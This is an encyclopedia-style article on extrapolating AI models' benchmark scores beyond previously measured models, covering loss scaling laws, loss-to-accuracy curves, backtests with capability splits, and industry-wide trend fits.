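# Extrapolating capability scores of AI models beyond the range of previously measured models

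## What it means to predict a score above the measured range

Extrapolating a capability score means estimating how well an AI model will do on a test when it is stronger than every model with known results on that test. These tests, called benchmarks, are fixed sets of problems, such as grade-school mathematics questions or programming tasks, with an agreed way of marking them. A model's score is usually the percentage of problems it gets right. Developers want these estimates before they pay for a large training run, and people who plan safety measures want them before a new model is released to the public. Many statistical methods can estimate a missing score, and most do it well when the model is much like the ones already measured, but a stronger model often differs too much from them.

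### Inputs, scores and the range

A forecaster predicts a model's benchmark score from inputs, which are facts about the model available without running the whole benchmark. The most common input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Others are the release date, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training text, and scores on other tests. The forecaster fits a method to models whose inputs and scores are known, then applies it to the inputs of another model, called the target model.

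The measured range is the span of inputs and scores covered by the models used in the fit. A related statistical term, which can be stricter, is the support, the set of input values that can occur in the data behind the fit. Suppose the models used in the fit have 1 billion to 100 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion to 10 trillion words of text, but developers always gave the larger models more text. A 100-billion-parameter model trained on only 100 billion words is within the range on each input separately, but it is outside the support because that combination never occurs.

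Extrapolation can be defined by the inputs to a prediction or by the score being predicted, and a case can meet either definition without meeting the other. Takashige, Suzumura and colleagues (2023) compare the two in *Is Self-Supervised Pretraining Good for Extrapolation in Molecular Property Prediction?*, which uses data on molecules rather than AI models. Under the input definition, a case counts as extrapolation when its input x lies outside the support of the training data. Under the score definition, which they adopt, a case counts when its score y is below the lowest or above the highest measured value, regardless of its x. They illustrate the difference with the sine function. Once a full wave has been measured, predicting values at larger x is extrapolation under the input definition but not the score definition, because those values also lie between −1 and 1.

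Both mismatches have happened with AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. It estimates that OpenAI used 3.8×10²⁶ operations to train GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, which is higher than its estimate for any earlier model. Yet GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, below the 142.7 of o1, which OpenAI had released two months before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, showed the opposite mismatch. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 6.6×10²⁵ operations, about a sixth of GPT-4.5's, and marks the estimate as speculative, but GPT-5 scored 150.0, higher than any model before it. Epoch AI attributes the lower compute to OpenAI's focus on post-training, which is the further training a model receives after its initial training on a large body of text.

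A rising curve fitted to compute alone would have predicted a lower score for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 scored 12 points higher. A forecaster could not have anticipated this error from GPT-5's compute, which was well within the measured range, because the error came from a change in something the curve did not include.

### What the forecaster has to work with

A prediction for an untrained model can use only inputs that its developers can fix in advance or guess: planned compute, planned size and amount of training text, and expected release date. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compares three formulas for predicting how often a model solves mathematics problems. One uses compute and another uses parameters and training text, so either could be applied before the model is trained. The third uses the probability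 that the model assigns to worked reference solutions, which developers can measure only once they have a model to run.

A model may also exist but have results on only part of a test, perhaps because a full run costs too much. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study this case in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They allow each target model at most 50 questions from a benchmark and use various methods to estimate its score on the whole benchmark. The forecaster is in a much better position here because the target's own answers are evidence. The simplest estimate is the target's average on 50 randomly chosen questions, which requires no results from other models.

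The third case is a model that already scores near 100% on the test. Predicting "close to 100%" for the next model is then easy, probably correct and nearly useless. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a benchmark cannot separate a bad model from an extremely bad one if both score 0%, or a very good model from an even better one if both score 100%. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an expected score of 25% for a model at 140 on the index and 72% for a model at 150. Putting 160 and 170 into the same formula gives about 96% and 99%. A ten-point gain on the index therefore raises the expected score by 47 percentage points in the middle of the benchmark, but by only about 4 near the top. A forecaster in this position does better to predict a score on a harder benchmark, or a position on a scale that has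 no maximum.

### A running example

Suppose three hypothetical models, trained with 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, score 30%, 45% and 60% on a benchmark. The extrapolation task is to predict the scores of models trained with 10²⁶, 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ operations.

| Method | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (copy the closest model) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Average of the two nearest neighbours | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
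| Decision tree with one model per group | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Straight line in the logarithm of compute | 75% | 90% | 105% |
| Straight line on the logit scale | 74% | 84% | 91% |

Nearest-neighbour methods average the scores of the measured models closest to the target. A decision tree sorts the measured models into groups by yes-or-no questions about their inputs, such as whether compute is above 3×10²⁴, and predicts the average score of the group a new model falls into. Every target with compute above 10²⁵ falls into the same group as the 10²⁵ model. Both methods predict a weighted average of measured scores, with weights that are zero or positive and add up to 1, so they cannot predict a score above the highest one measured, which is 60% here. Adding inputs, adding models that score below 60%, or averaging a thousand trees into a random forest does not change this limit. To get a forecast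 above 60%, the forecaster has to add a measured model that scores higher or change what the method predicts, for example to the gap between two models instead of a score.

Methods without this cap can still behave as if they had one. Takashige and colleagues trained a neural network called Graphormer on molecules below a certain value of an electronic property, then tested it on molecules above that value. The network could output higher values, but its predictions hardly rose past a certain level, and its average error was 0.692, compared with 0.091 for molecules inside the range. Preliminary training on the structure of the molecules, without their property values, slightly improved the ranking of the unseen molecules, but the predicted values were still wrong. Because this evidence comes from chemistry, it is only a reason to suspect that predictions of AI models' scores could have the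 same problem.

The straight line has the opposite defect. It gains 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so it reaches 100% at about 4.6×10²⁷ operations and gives an impossible score of 105% at 10²⁸.

One fix is to use the logit scale, which converts a score p, expressed as a fraction, to ln(p/(1−p)). A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6, and the value grows without limit as the score approaches 100%. Scores below 50% become negative, so 10% becomes −2.2. The three invented models have values of −0.85, −0.20 and 0.41. The best straight line through them rises by about 0.63 for each tenfold increase in compute and gives 1.04, 1.67 and 2.29 for the three targets. Converting these back with p = 1/(1+e^(−z)), where z is the value on the logit scale, gives scores of 74%, 84% and 91%. Epoch AI's index uses the same logistic curve, with a model's estimated capability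 in place of compute.

A forecast made on the logit scale always converts back to a score between 0% and 100%, but that score can still be wrong. The scale also has no finite value for a score of exactly 0% or 100%. Epoch AI's statistical model has the same problem, so Epoch AI changes such scores to 0.1% or 99.9% before fitting. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing alone earns about 25%, so a scale with a floor of 0% misdescribes the weakest models unless the forecaster first subtracts the effect of guessing.

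The measured scores are too imprecise to justify choosing one line over the other. The plain line passes through all three scores exactly and the logit line comes within 0.4 percentage points of each, but on a benchmark of 100 questions, a score of 45% has a sampling error of about 5 points. The lines' predictions differ by 1 point at 10²⁶, by 6 at 10²⁷ and by 14 at 10²⁸.

### Backtests and capability splits

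Because a formula can fit well inside the measured range and still predict poorly beyond it, forecasters backtest their methods. They hide some known results, fit the method to the rest, and compare its predictions with the hidden results. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to predict the scores of a 12-billion-parameter model from the openly available Pythia family, trained with about 2.16×10²² operations. They set a cap on compute, fitted their formula only to Pythia models and partly trained versions below the cap, extended the formula to the target's compute, and recorded the error. They then repeated this with different caps. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the compute formula became reliable only when the cap was within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. When the measure was success at least once in 10,000 attempts, the cap had to be within a factor of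 about 30.

If that limit carried over to the running example, the target at 10²⁷ would be at the edge of what one can predict from models up to 10²⁵, and the target at 10²⁸ would be beyond it. But the figure comes from one family of small models, so the actual limit for the example could be lower or higher.

A small backtest on the running example fits each method to the other two models and predicts the score of the 10²⁵ model, which is 60%. Nearest neighbour predicts 45%, because it cannot predict above the highest score in its data. The plain line predicts 60% and the logit line 61%, so both pass. But the test reaches only one factor of ten past the data, so it provides almost no evidence about which line to trust three factors of ten out.

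Which results the tester hides matters as much as how many. If the tester hides 25 of 100 measured models at random, nearly every hidden model has remaining models both above and below it, so the test is of interpolation, or filling gaps inside the range. Even a nearest-neighbour average can do well on it. In a capability split, the tester fits the method on weaker models and tests it on stronger ones. Takashige and colleagues use a strict form in which every value in the fitted data is lower than every value in the hidden data.

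Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. In the random split, they fitted the methods on three quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In the capability split, they fitted on the lowest-scoring half and predicted the scores of the top 30%. One method takes the target model's answers to 50 random questions and estimates its full score with a regression fitted on the other models. Its average error was 2.9 percentage points under the random split and 13.6 under the capability split. Simply averaging the target's results on 50 random questions, without using any other models, gave errors of 4.8 and 4.6 points. A tester who looked only at the random split would therefore choose the regression, and for a stronger model would get about three times the error of the simple average. The regression is linear, so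 its predictions are not capped as a decision tree's are. Its errors grew as the target's pattern of right and wrong answers became less like those of the models used for fitting.

Schaeffer and colleagues hold out the models with high compute, while Zhang and colleagues hold out those with high scores. These orderings can disagree, as they do for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Holding out high scorers also favours models that did better than their inputs would suggest, so a method that predicts from those inputs will tend to look too pessimistic. When only a target model's planned compute is known, holding out models by compute more closely matches the actual prediction task.

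### Why the problem keeps coming back

Forecasters cannot wait for stronger models to fill in the range, because the top of the range moves too quickly. By Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. That was the first of 17 changes of leader up to June 2026, each of which raised the top of the measured range. The median leader kept its place for about seven weeks.

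The count includes any increase as a change of leader, though Epoch AI notes that some increases fall within the margin of error. According to Epoch AI, the leading index value has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or roughly 2 points every seven weeks. The 90% interval for o1 alone is nearly 3 points wide. Predicting the next leader's score therefore often means extrapolating only slightly above the measured range, while predicting the leader's score a year ahead means extrapolating about 14 points above it.

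Single benchmarks tend to saturate sooner than the index does, within one to three years by Epoch AI's estimate, and a replacement starts with few measured models and most of its scores near the bottom. But Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in, so values can shift slightly even for models whose own results have not changed. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organisation also moved the index to a new statistical model in November 2026. A backtest that uses today's index values for old models therefore includes some information that a forecaster at the time did not have.

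## Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

Extrapolation is easiest to control when one developer trains a series of models with the same architecture, mix of training text and rules for choosing training settings, and changes only the size of the model and the amount of text. The forecaster fits a formula to results from the small, cheap models and uses it to predict the result for a large, expensive one. Usually, the forecaster first predicts the large model's loss, then converts that loss into a benchmark score. The second step is much less reliable.

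### The loss formula

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.53 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8%, and a loss of 1.96 to about 14%.

The most widely used formula for loss comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, usually called the Chinchilla study:

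L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calls E the irreducible error, the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text. It is above zero because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited training text. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

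*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that used a reconstructed part of the original data, estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With that α, doubling the number of parameters reduces the size term by 21%, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a hundred billion. Forecasters who extrapolate beyond the measured range assume that this percentage stays the same. The table applies the formula to three models, each with 20 training tokens per parameter. Compute is approximately 6 × N × D operations.

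| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2×10²⁰ | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2×10²² | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2×10²⁴ | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.96 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.40 and the second by only 0.18, because the loss is approaching E. A power law without E, fitted to the first two rows, would predict a loss of 1.79 for the largest model, which is below the floor of 1.82. Leaving out E also distorts the fitted exponents, because the constant part of the loss makes the total fall proportionally more slowly than the rest. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), they can easily be too small by more than a factor of two.

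### Fitting the formula and reading it off

The forecaster must find five numbers: E, A, B, α and β. The developer trains small models with different combinations of N and D and records each one's loss. For any candidate set of five numbers, the forecaster compares the logarithm of the predicted loss with the logarithm of the measured loss, so that a 1% error counts equally at every loss level. In the standard procedure, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes it, the forecaster then applies a Huber function with a threshold of 0.001 to these differences. The function squares differences below the threshold and counts larger ones in proportion to their size, which keeps a few bad runs from dominating the fit.

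A search algorithm then adjusts the five numbers to minimize the average. The search can get stuck at a poor solution, so the forecaster starts it from every point of a grid (4,500 points in the Chinchilla procedure) and keeps the best result. Researchers have argued about which parameters to count towards N, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* tried three ways of counting and found that the five fitted values hardly changed.

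The forecaster puts the large model's planned N and D into the fitted formula to predict its loss. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that uncertainty in the exponent widens the forecast's range with the logarithm of the distance from the small runs. If the exponent for compute is too high by 0.02, the predicted loss above the floor is about 4.5% too low at ten times the largest measured compute and about 13% too low at a thousand times. Uncertainty in E widens the range further.

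### Held-out tests of loss

Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, tested the Chinchilla formula on the Chinchilla study's own runs. When they fitted it to all the runs, it described the data well, including the runs with the most compute. They then fitted it only to low-compute runs and predicted held-out runs with up to 50 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. These predictions were clearly less accurate than the full fit, and they got worse as the gap in compute grew.

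Their own formula comes from a simplified picture of training, in which the model descends noisily into a bowl with infinitely many directions, each mattering less than the one before. A model with N parameters can move only along the first N directions. Its loss is the sum of four parts: the lowest possible loss, the error in the directions it cannot move along, the error that remains in the other directions after a given number of updates, and the noise from estimating each update on a limited batch of text. The Chinchilla formula has no term for this noise, so it cannot predict the effect of changing the batch size. On models with up to 2 billion parameters, Li and Maddison's formula predicted loss better than the Chinchilla formula did at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs used for fitting. But those runs were so small that even their largest runs used about 6×10¹⁹ operations,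 half the compute of the smallest model in the table above.

*Skaling* (2026) also faults the form of the Chinchilla formula, which adds separate terms for model size and data, and proposes a formula in which the two interact. It fitted both formulas to the lower-compute runs in a collection named Farseer and used them to predict 112 higher-compute runs. The new formula's average error was 0.60%, about a quarter of the Chinchilla formula's. The Chinchilla formula's error was 3.47% on models whose ratio of data to size was close to the best for their compute, which are the models developers most need to predict. For those models, a simple power law fitted at one fixed ratio did slightly better than the new formula (0.77% against 0.88%), so a developer who has already settled on a ratio may not need the more complicated formula.

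Another 2026 comparison sets a power law against a curved surface. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, took 245 digitised Chinchilla runs and fitted both to models with at most 4 billion parameters. The curved surface is log-quadratic. With u = ln N and v = ln D, it is

ln L = c₀ + c₁u + c₂v + c₃u² + c₄v² + c₅uv

so the rate of improvement can itself change with size and data. On 23 held-out models above 4 billion parameters, the power law's average error was 1.34% and the log-quadratic surface's 0.79%.

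There were 24 models above that size, however. Zhao and Ren had removed runs with a loss above 3.15 from the fit to exclude models that had trained only briefly, and one of the large models also exceeded that loss. With it included, the errors rise to 2.34% and 1.86%, which implies that both formulas missed that model by about 25%. A power law fitted to all the small runs, including the high-loss ones, had an average error of 1.92% on the other 23 models and 1.96% on all 24, so it missed that model by only about 3%. A forecaster does not know a future model's loss and could only guess from its planned size and data whether the filter would remove it.

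The log-quadratic surface also cannot level off at a floor, so far enough out its forecast must either turn upwards or fall towards zero. It describes the curve well locally, and the test shows that it can predict somewhat larger models, but a forecaster has no reason to trust it for models several orders of magnitude larger.

One test outside language modelling had the advantage that researchers made the fit before the target models existed. *Predict before you train* (2026) used models of particle-physics data, trained with up to 3×10¹⁸ operations, to predict the loss of five later models with up to 113 times as much compute. All five predictions came within 1%, with an average error of 0.26%. A loss formula can evidently hold over a hundredfold increase in compute when the training recipe does not change, but results from five models of physics data don't show how far a formula will hold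 for a particular language-model recipe.

### From loss to accuracy

To turn a loss forecast into a benchmark score, the forecaster takes models for which both are known and fits a second curve. A common choice is the logistic curve

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where b is the score from guessing, a is the distance from there to the top, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint and k is the steepness.

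Small errors in loss can become large ones in accuracy. Take an invented test with four options per question, on which accuracy goes from 25% to 100% with L₀ = 2.0 and k = 10. The three models in the table would score 25%, 41% and 71%. If the loss forecast for the largest model were 1% too high, the predicted score would be 67%, and if it were 1% too low, 74%. An error that counts as a success in the loss tests costs three or four points here, even though the forecaster knows the second curve exactly. In practice the forecaster has to estimate that curve from the smaller models, and a model that scores no better than guessing reveals almost nothing about where the midpoint is. (One proposed remedy, in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), is to make the test easier with hints so that small models score above zero.)

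On many tasks, accuracy does not follow a curve that is easy to extend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues, looking for a straight-line relationship between accuracy and a transformed loss (for instance, the exponentiated loss), since a straight line is the easiest to extend. The fit was close on 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28, accuracy fell as models improved, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

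The 39% is the share of tasks with a close fit, not the share forecast successfully. Scores that jump may still follow a logistic curve, which a forecaster could fit with models on both sides of the jump. But a close fit inside the measured range may fail above it. The figure also describes one collection of models and tasks. Even so, a forecaster with a new benchmark should not assume that it belongs to the minority with close fits.

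*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy directly from compute, without first predicting loss. The paper fits its formula to runs between 3×10¹⁸ and 6×10²¹ operations and tests it on runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error below 3 percentage points. It excludes runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing because those scores were too noisy. This is good evidence that compute can predict accuracy within one training recipe, but the extrapolation is much shorter than in the best tests of loss prediction.

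### How multiple-choice scoring loses the signal

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains some of the loss of predictability. The study examined five families of models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, it measured how well the score at each stage of marking tracked training compute across the models in a family. The results at each stage for ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, were as follows.

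1. The model assigns a log probability to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. For about 90% of the questions, the correlation between this number and compute was above 0.75.
2. Exponentiating turns the log probability into an ordinary probability. The order of the models stays the same, so their rank correlation with compute does too.
3. The scorer discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75.
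4. The scorer gives one mark if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. The share fell further.

The wrong options cause most of the loss of predictability at the third stage. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 2% to the correct answer and 1% to the only wrong option. The correct answer has 67% of their combined probability, so the model is scored as correct. A larger model assigns 4% to the correct answer but 5% to the wrong option, so the correct answer's share falls to 44% and the model is scored as incorrect. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how the probability of the correct answer would grow could not have predicted this without also predicting the probability of the wrong option.

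Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which avoids the all-or-nothing marking of the last stage by measuring how far the option probabilities are from a perfect answer. It tracked compute about as well as the third-stage probabilities did. Smoother marking therefore does not recover what the rescaling lost if the score still depends on the wrong options.

Their correlations are for single questions. A benchmark score averages over hundreds of questions, which cancels some of the fluctuation, so the drop from 90% to 40% does not mean that the whole benchmark becomes equally unpredictable. The mechanism also applies only to questions with a fixed list of wrong options, so it explains much of the trouble with the tests of that period, but not errors on benchmarks such as GSM8K, where the model writes its own answer.

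### Where the curves go wrong

Within a single series of models, the measured range is often too short to show that the curve is bending. Zhao and Ren give a clear example from Pythia, the open model family used in the previous section's backtest. They used the five smallest models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, to predict the loss of the models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on LAMBADA, a set of text passages. A power law without a floor had an average error of 21.98%, and its predicted loss for the largest model was 0.50 too low. Adding a floor cut the average error to 5.89%. On a second set of Pythia models, trained on text without duplicates, the error fell from 22.13% to 10.22%.

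Adding more terms does not solve this problem. A version with five terms fitted the small Pythia models best, but its predictions for the large ones were off by 33.4%, because several combinations of terms fit almost equally well over such a short range. Training more models between the existing sizes does not help either. Zhao and Ren instead recommend a wider spread between the smallest and largest models in the fit.

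The slope can also change, so that one power law describes the small models and another the large ones. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports such a break. A single power law with a floor gave losses that were too low for the smallest runs and too high for the largest. Its exponent also depended on the floor allowed in the fit, and was about 0.048 with a low floor and about 0.074 with a high one. Each hundredfold increase in compute shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by 20% with the first exponent and by 29% with the second. The paper instead uses two power-law terms, one for the steep early part and one for the slower later part. This fits better, but a forecaster whose measured models are all on one side of a break has no data from which to estimate the slope on the other side.

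On some tasks, scores fall over part of the range as models improve. The data of Gadre and colleagues showed this pattern for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. But when Lourie and colleagues in 2025 used models from another study and measured loss on the same text, accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose cleanly as loss fell. The two studies differed in details such as the architecture, the wording of the task and the number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first study but none in the second, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. A flat or reversing curve may therefore result from the test set-up or the choice of models, so a forecaster has to check the trend in the set-up that will apply to the target model.

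A change of recipe or dataset is the most serious of these failures, because the old curve then describes a different series of models. Even changing only the text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between training datasets. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models reached good accuracy sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models reached it sooner when loss was measured on a collection of computer code.

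Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting error in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. They fitted a logistic curve from loss to accuracy for each of 66 tasks on one suite of models. The curves' error was about four times as large on Pythia and on OLMo-Hybrid, a model with a different architecture, as on new runs of the original suite that differed only in their random starting point. The researchers used the true loss of every target model as input, so the whole error came from predicting accuracy from loss.

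Loss is easier to predict after a change in training data if the formula accounts for the data. *InfoLaw* (2026) accounts for the mixture of high- and low-quality text and for repeated text. Its average error was 0.15% and its largest was 0.96% on unseen mixtures and on models of up to 7 billion parameters, larger than those used in the fit. The formula covers only the kind of change it describes, so it does not help with a new architecture. It also predicts only loss, which the forecaster still has to convert into a capability score.

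### Learned predictors

If no single curve suits every task, a neural network can learn the curve shapes from many past training runs. Hu and colleagues propose such a network, called NeuNeu. They trained it on 9,504 accuracy curves, taken from 144 runs with accuracy recorded on 66 tasks throughout training. The runs covered six model sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and 24 training datasets.

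NeuNeu is a neural network that predicts a range for a target model's accuracy after a chosen amount of further training. Its inputs are the model's accuracies so far, the compute used between those measurements, and the probability the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. Reducing those probabilities to an average loss would lose information, because two models with the same average loss can differ in which tokens they predict well. NeuNeu's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile contained the true accuracy 77.6% of the time, close to the intended 80%.

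Across all the tests, NeuNeu's mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the logistic curves. The gain varied a lot by task. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely ending of a passage, the error fell from 4.0 points to 0.5, but on BoolQ it fell only from 6.5 to 5.3.

The network learned from models with at most 1 billion parameters, and the tests include larger ones: Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-Hybrid. But the average of 1.99 also covers many runs within the training size range, and in every test the network received the accuracies from the first 20% of the target's own training run. A developer can therefore use it to decide whether to continue a run, but not to forecast the accuracy of a model whose training has not begun.

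This access to the target also affects the comparison, since the logistic curves used the target's true loss but none of its early accuracies. A version of NeuNeu without any loss information achieved roughly 90% of the improvement over the logistic curves. However, early accuracies alone do not explain the gain, because an older network that also received them, but was trained on learning curves in general, did only about as well as the logistic curves. The gain seems to come from combining early results from the target with training on results from other language models.

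### Better-tuned small runs

Some of the failures may come from poorly tuned small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that bad tuning is the main reason researchers have found small runs unreliable. Tuning means choosing the settings of a training run, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. The loss formula is meant to describe models with nearly the best settings for their size. If some of the measured models are tuned worse than others, the fitted curve mixes the effect of scale with the effect of poor settings.

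They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters, fitted the loss formula to the best run at each scale, and tested it on models with 268 million, about eight times the size of the largest in the fit. With only 4 random combinations of settings per scale, there was no visible curve. With 16 it was still too noisy to estimate, and with 64 it was clear but extrapolated poorly. The formula predicted the larger models accurately only with 256. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training also cut the squared error on the test models by 98%, while different ways of counting parameters made little difference.

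Small models need this long search because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A search of four combinations would have about a 28% chance of finding one that good for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. A short search tends to leave the smallest models with a worse loss than they could reach, which can make the curve too steep and the forecast too optimistic. A long search is practical for small models because one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million.

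In the same experiments, Lourie and colleagues (2026) repeated the fit on independent samples of 128 runs at each of the four small scales. The resulting curves agreed near the data but diverged farther away, where the forecast depends mostly on E. The estimates of E varied widely because small runs can't be used to estimate it precisely while their loss is still well above it. Careful tuning therefore supports a forecast over roughly a factor of ten in model size, but not an arbitrary jump from tiny models to the largest ones.

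They suggest that a developer choosing between two recipes can skip the accuracy step. Drawing on earlier work, they argue that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even when nobody can predict what those capabilities will be. The better recipe is then the one that reaches a given loss with less compute, and the developer can identify it without forecasting benchmark scores. Someone who needs the score itself still has to estimate the second curve. The argument also stops applying when the training data changes, as it generally does between one developer's models and another's.

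## Trend curves fitted across many developers' models

Forecasters can pool the published scores of many developers' models and fit a single curve through them. This doesn't require training a series of small models on one recipe, which few forecasters can do, or knowing the recipe of the stronger model they want to predict, which its developer usually keeps secret. The curve doesn't account for differences in the models' architecture, training text and post-training, so it describes how scores have risen across the industry, with a lot of scatter around the trend.

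The curve is usually the S-shaped logistic curve that forecasters also use to turn loss into accuracy, with training compute or release date in place of loss:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(a + bx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the date or the logarithm of compute, a sets where the rise happens, and b sets how steep it is. Many forecasters fix the floor at 0% and the ceiling at 100%, which makes the curve a straight line on the logit scale.

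### An early backtest on compute

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) summarises an early backtest of this approach by David Owen. He collected results for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute, on two large question collections, BIG-Bench and MMLU.

Raw compute is a poor basis for comparing such models, because some developers train a small model on far more text than is efficient to make it cheap to run. Owen therefore used a loss formula to estimate each model's loss from its size and training text, then calculated the model's scaled compute, which is the least compute that could have reached the same loss. With the values from *Chinchilla Scaling*, a model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens uses 1.2×10²³ operations and has a predicted loss of 2.04. A model with 25 billion parameters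 and 500 billion tokens would reach that loss with 7.5×10²² operations, which is therefore the smaller model's scaled compute.

Owen fitted S-curves to the scores of the models with less scaled compute and used the curves to predict the scores of those with more. His predictions of a benchmark's overall score were off by an average of 6 percentage points when he extrapolated across one order of magnitude of scaled compute, and by more when he extrapolated further. The three invented models in the running example gain 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute, so an error of 6 points would be two fifths of that gain.

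Scores on individual tasks were harder to predict than the overall score. Errors were below 10% for more than half of the tasks but much larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks. Like predicting accuracy from loss, the method also requires some models that already score above the floor.

### Six routes from compute or date to a score

Developers of the strongest models no longer disclose their compute, but the models' release dates are public. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares compute and release date as inputs for predicting benchmark scores, using three methods with each.

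The one-step route fits an S-curve directly from the input to the score. The other routes go through an intermediate measure of general capability, z. They first fit a straight line from the input to z, then an S-curve from z to the score:

z = cx + d, then score = σ(ez + f)

The variable z is either PC-1, a common factor that summarises a model's scores on several benchmarks in a single number, or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick which of two models' answers they prefer.

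The backtest used 38 models with both Elo ratings and scores on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each route to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. When they calculated the common factor, they left out the benchmark they were predicting and used only data available at that point. They measured the error only on frontier models, those that no model with an earlier date (or less compute) had beaten.

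| Route to the benchmark score | Error starting from compute | Error starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through the common factor | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

These are root-mean-square errors, which count large misses more heavily than a plain average does. The route from date through the common factor had the lowest error, followed by the route from date through Elo. Pimpale and colleagues chose the Elo route for their forecasts of three agent benchmarks because nearly all leading models have Elo ratings, but many lack some benchmark results.

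Substituting the first equation into the second gives σ(ecx + ed + f), an S-curve in x with two free numbers, so the two-step routes produce the same shape of curve as the direct route. But the direct route fits its curve to frontier models only, while the two-step routes fit the line to frontier models and the S-curve to every model. Weaker models can therefore help show how capability turns into a score, even though they are not used to fit the date trend. Pimpale and colleagues also expected the intermediate measure to reduce some of the noise.

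The ranking of the routes is still uncertain. Some test periods lasted only two months and contained very few frontier models, so one or two large errors could account for the 19.7 points. The backtest supports using release date for forecasts a few months ahead, but it provides little evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

### Predicting the best model and predicting the average one

In another test, Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models in a later period, instead of only the frontier ones. Release date was the worst input, with an error of 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for compute, 8.0 for Elo and 6.8 for the common factor. Developers keep releasing small models alongside their largest ones, so release date is a poor predictor of how good a particular model is. It better predicts how good the best model is, because that model reflects the most compute and the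 best methods of its time. If enough developers release small models, the average score can stay flat while the best score rises.

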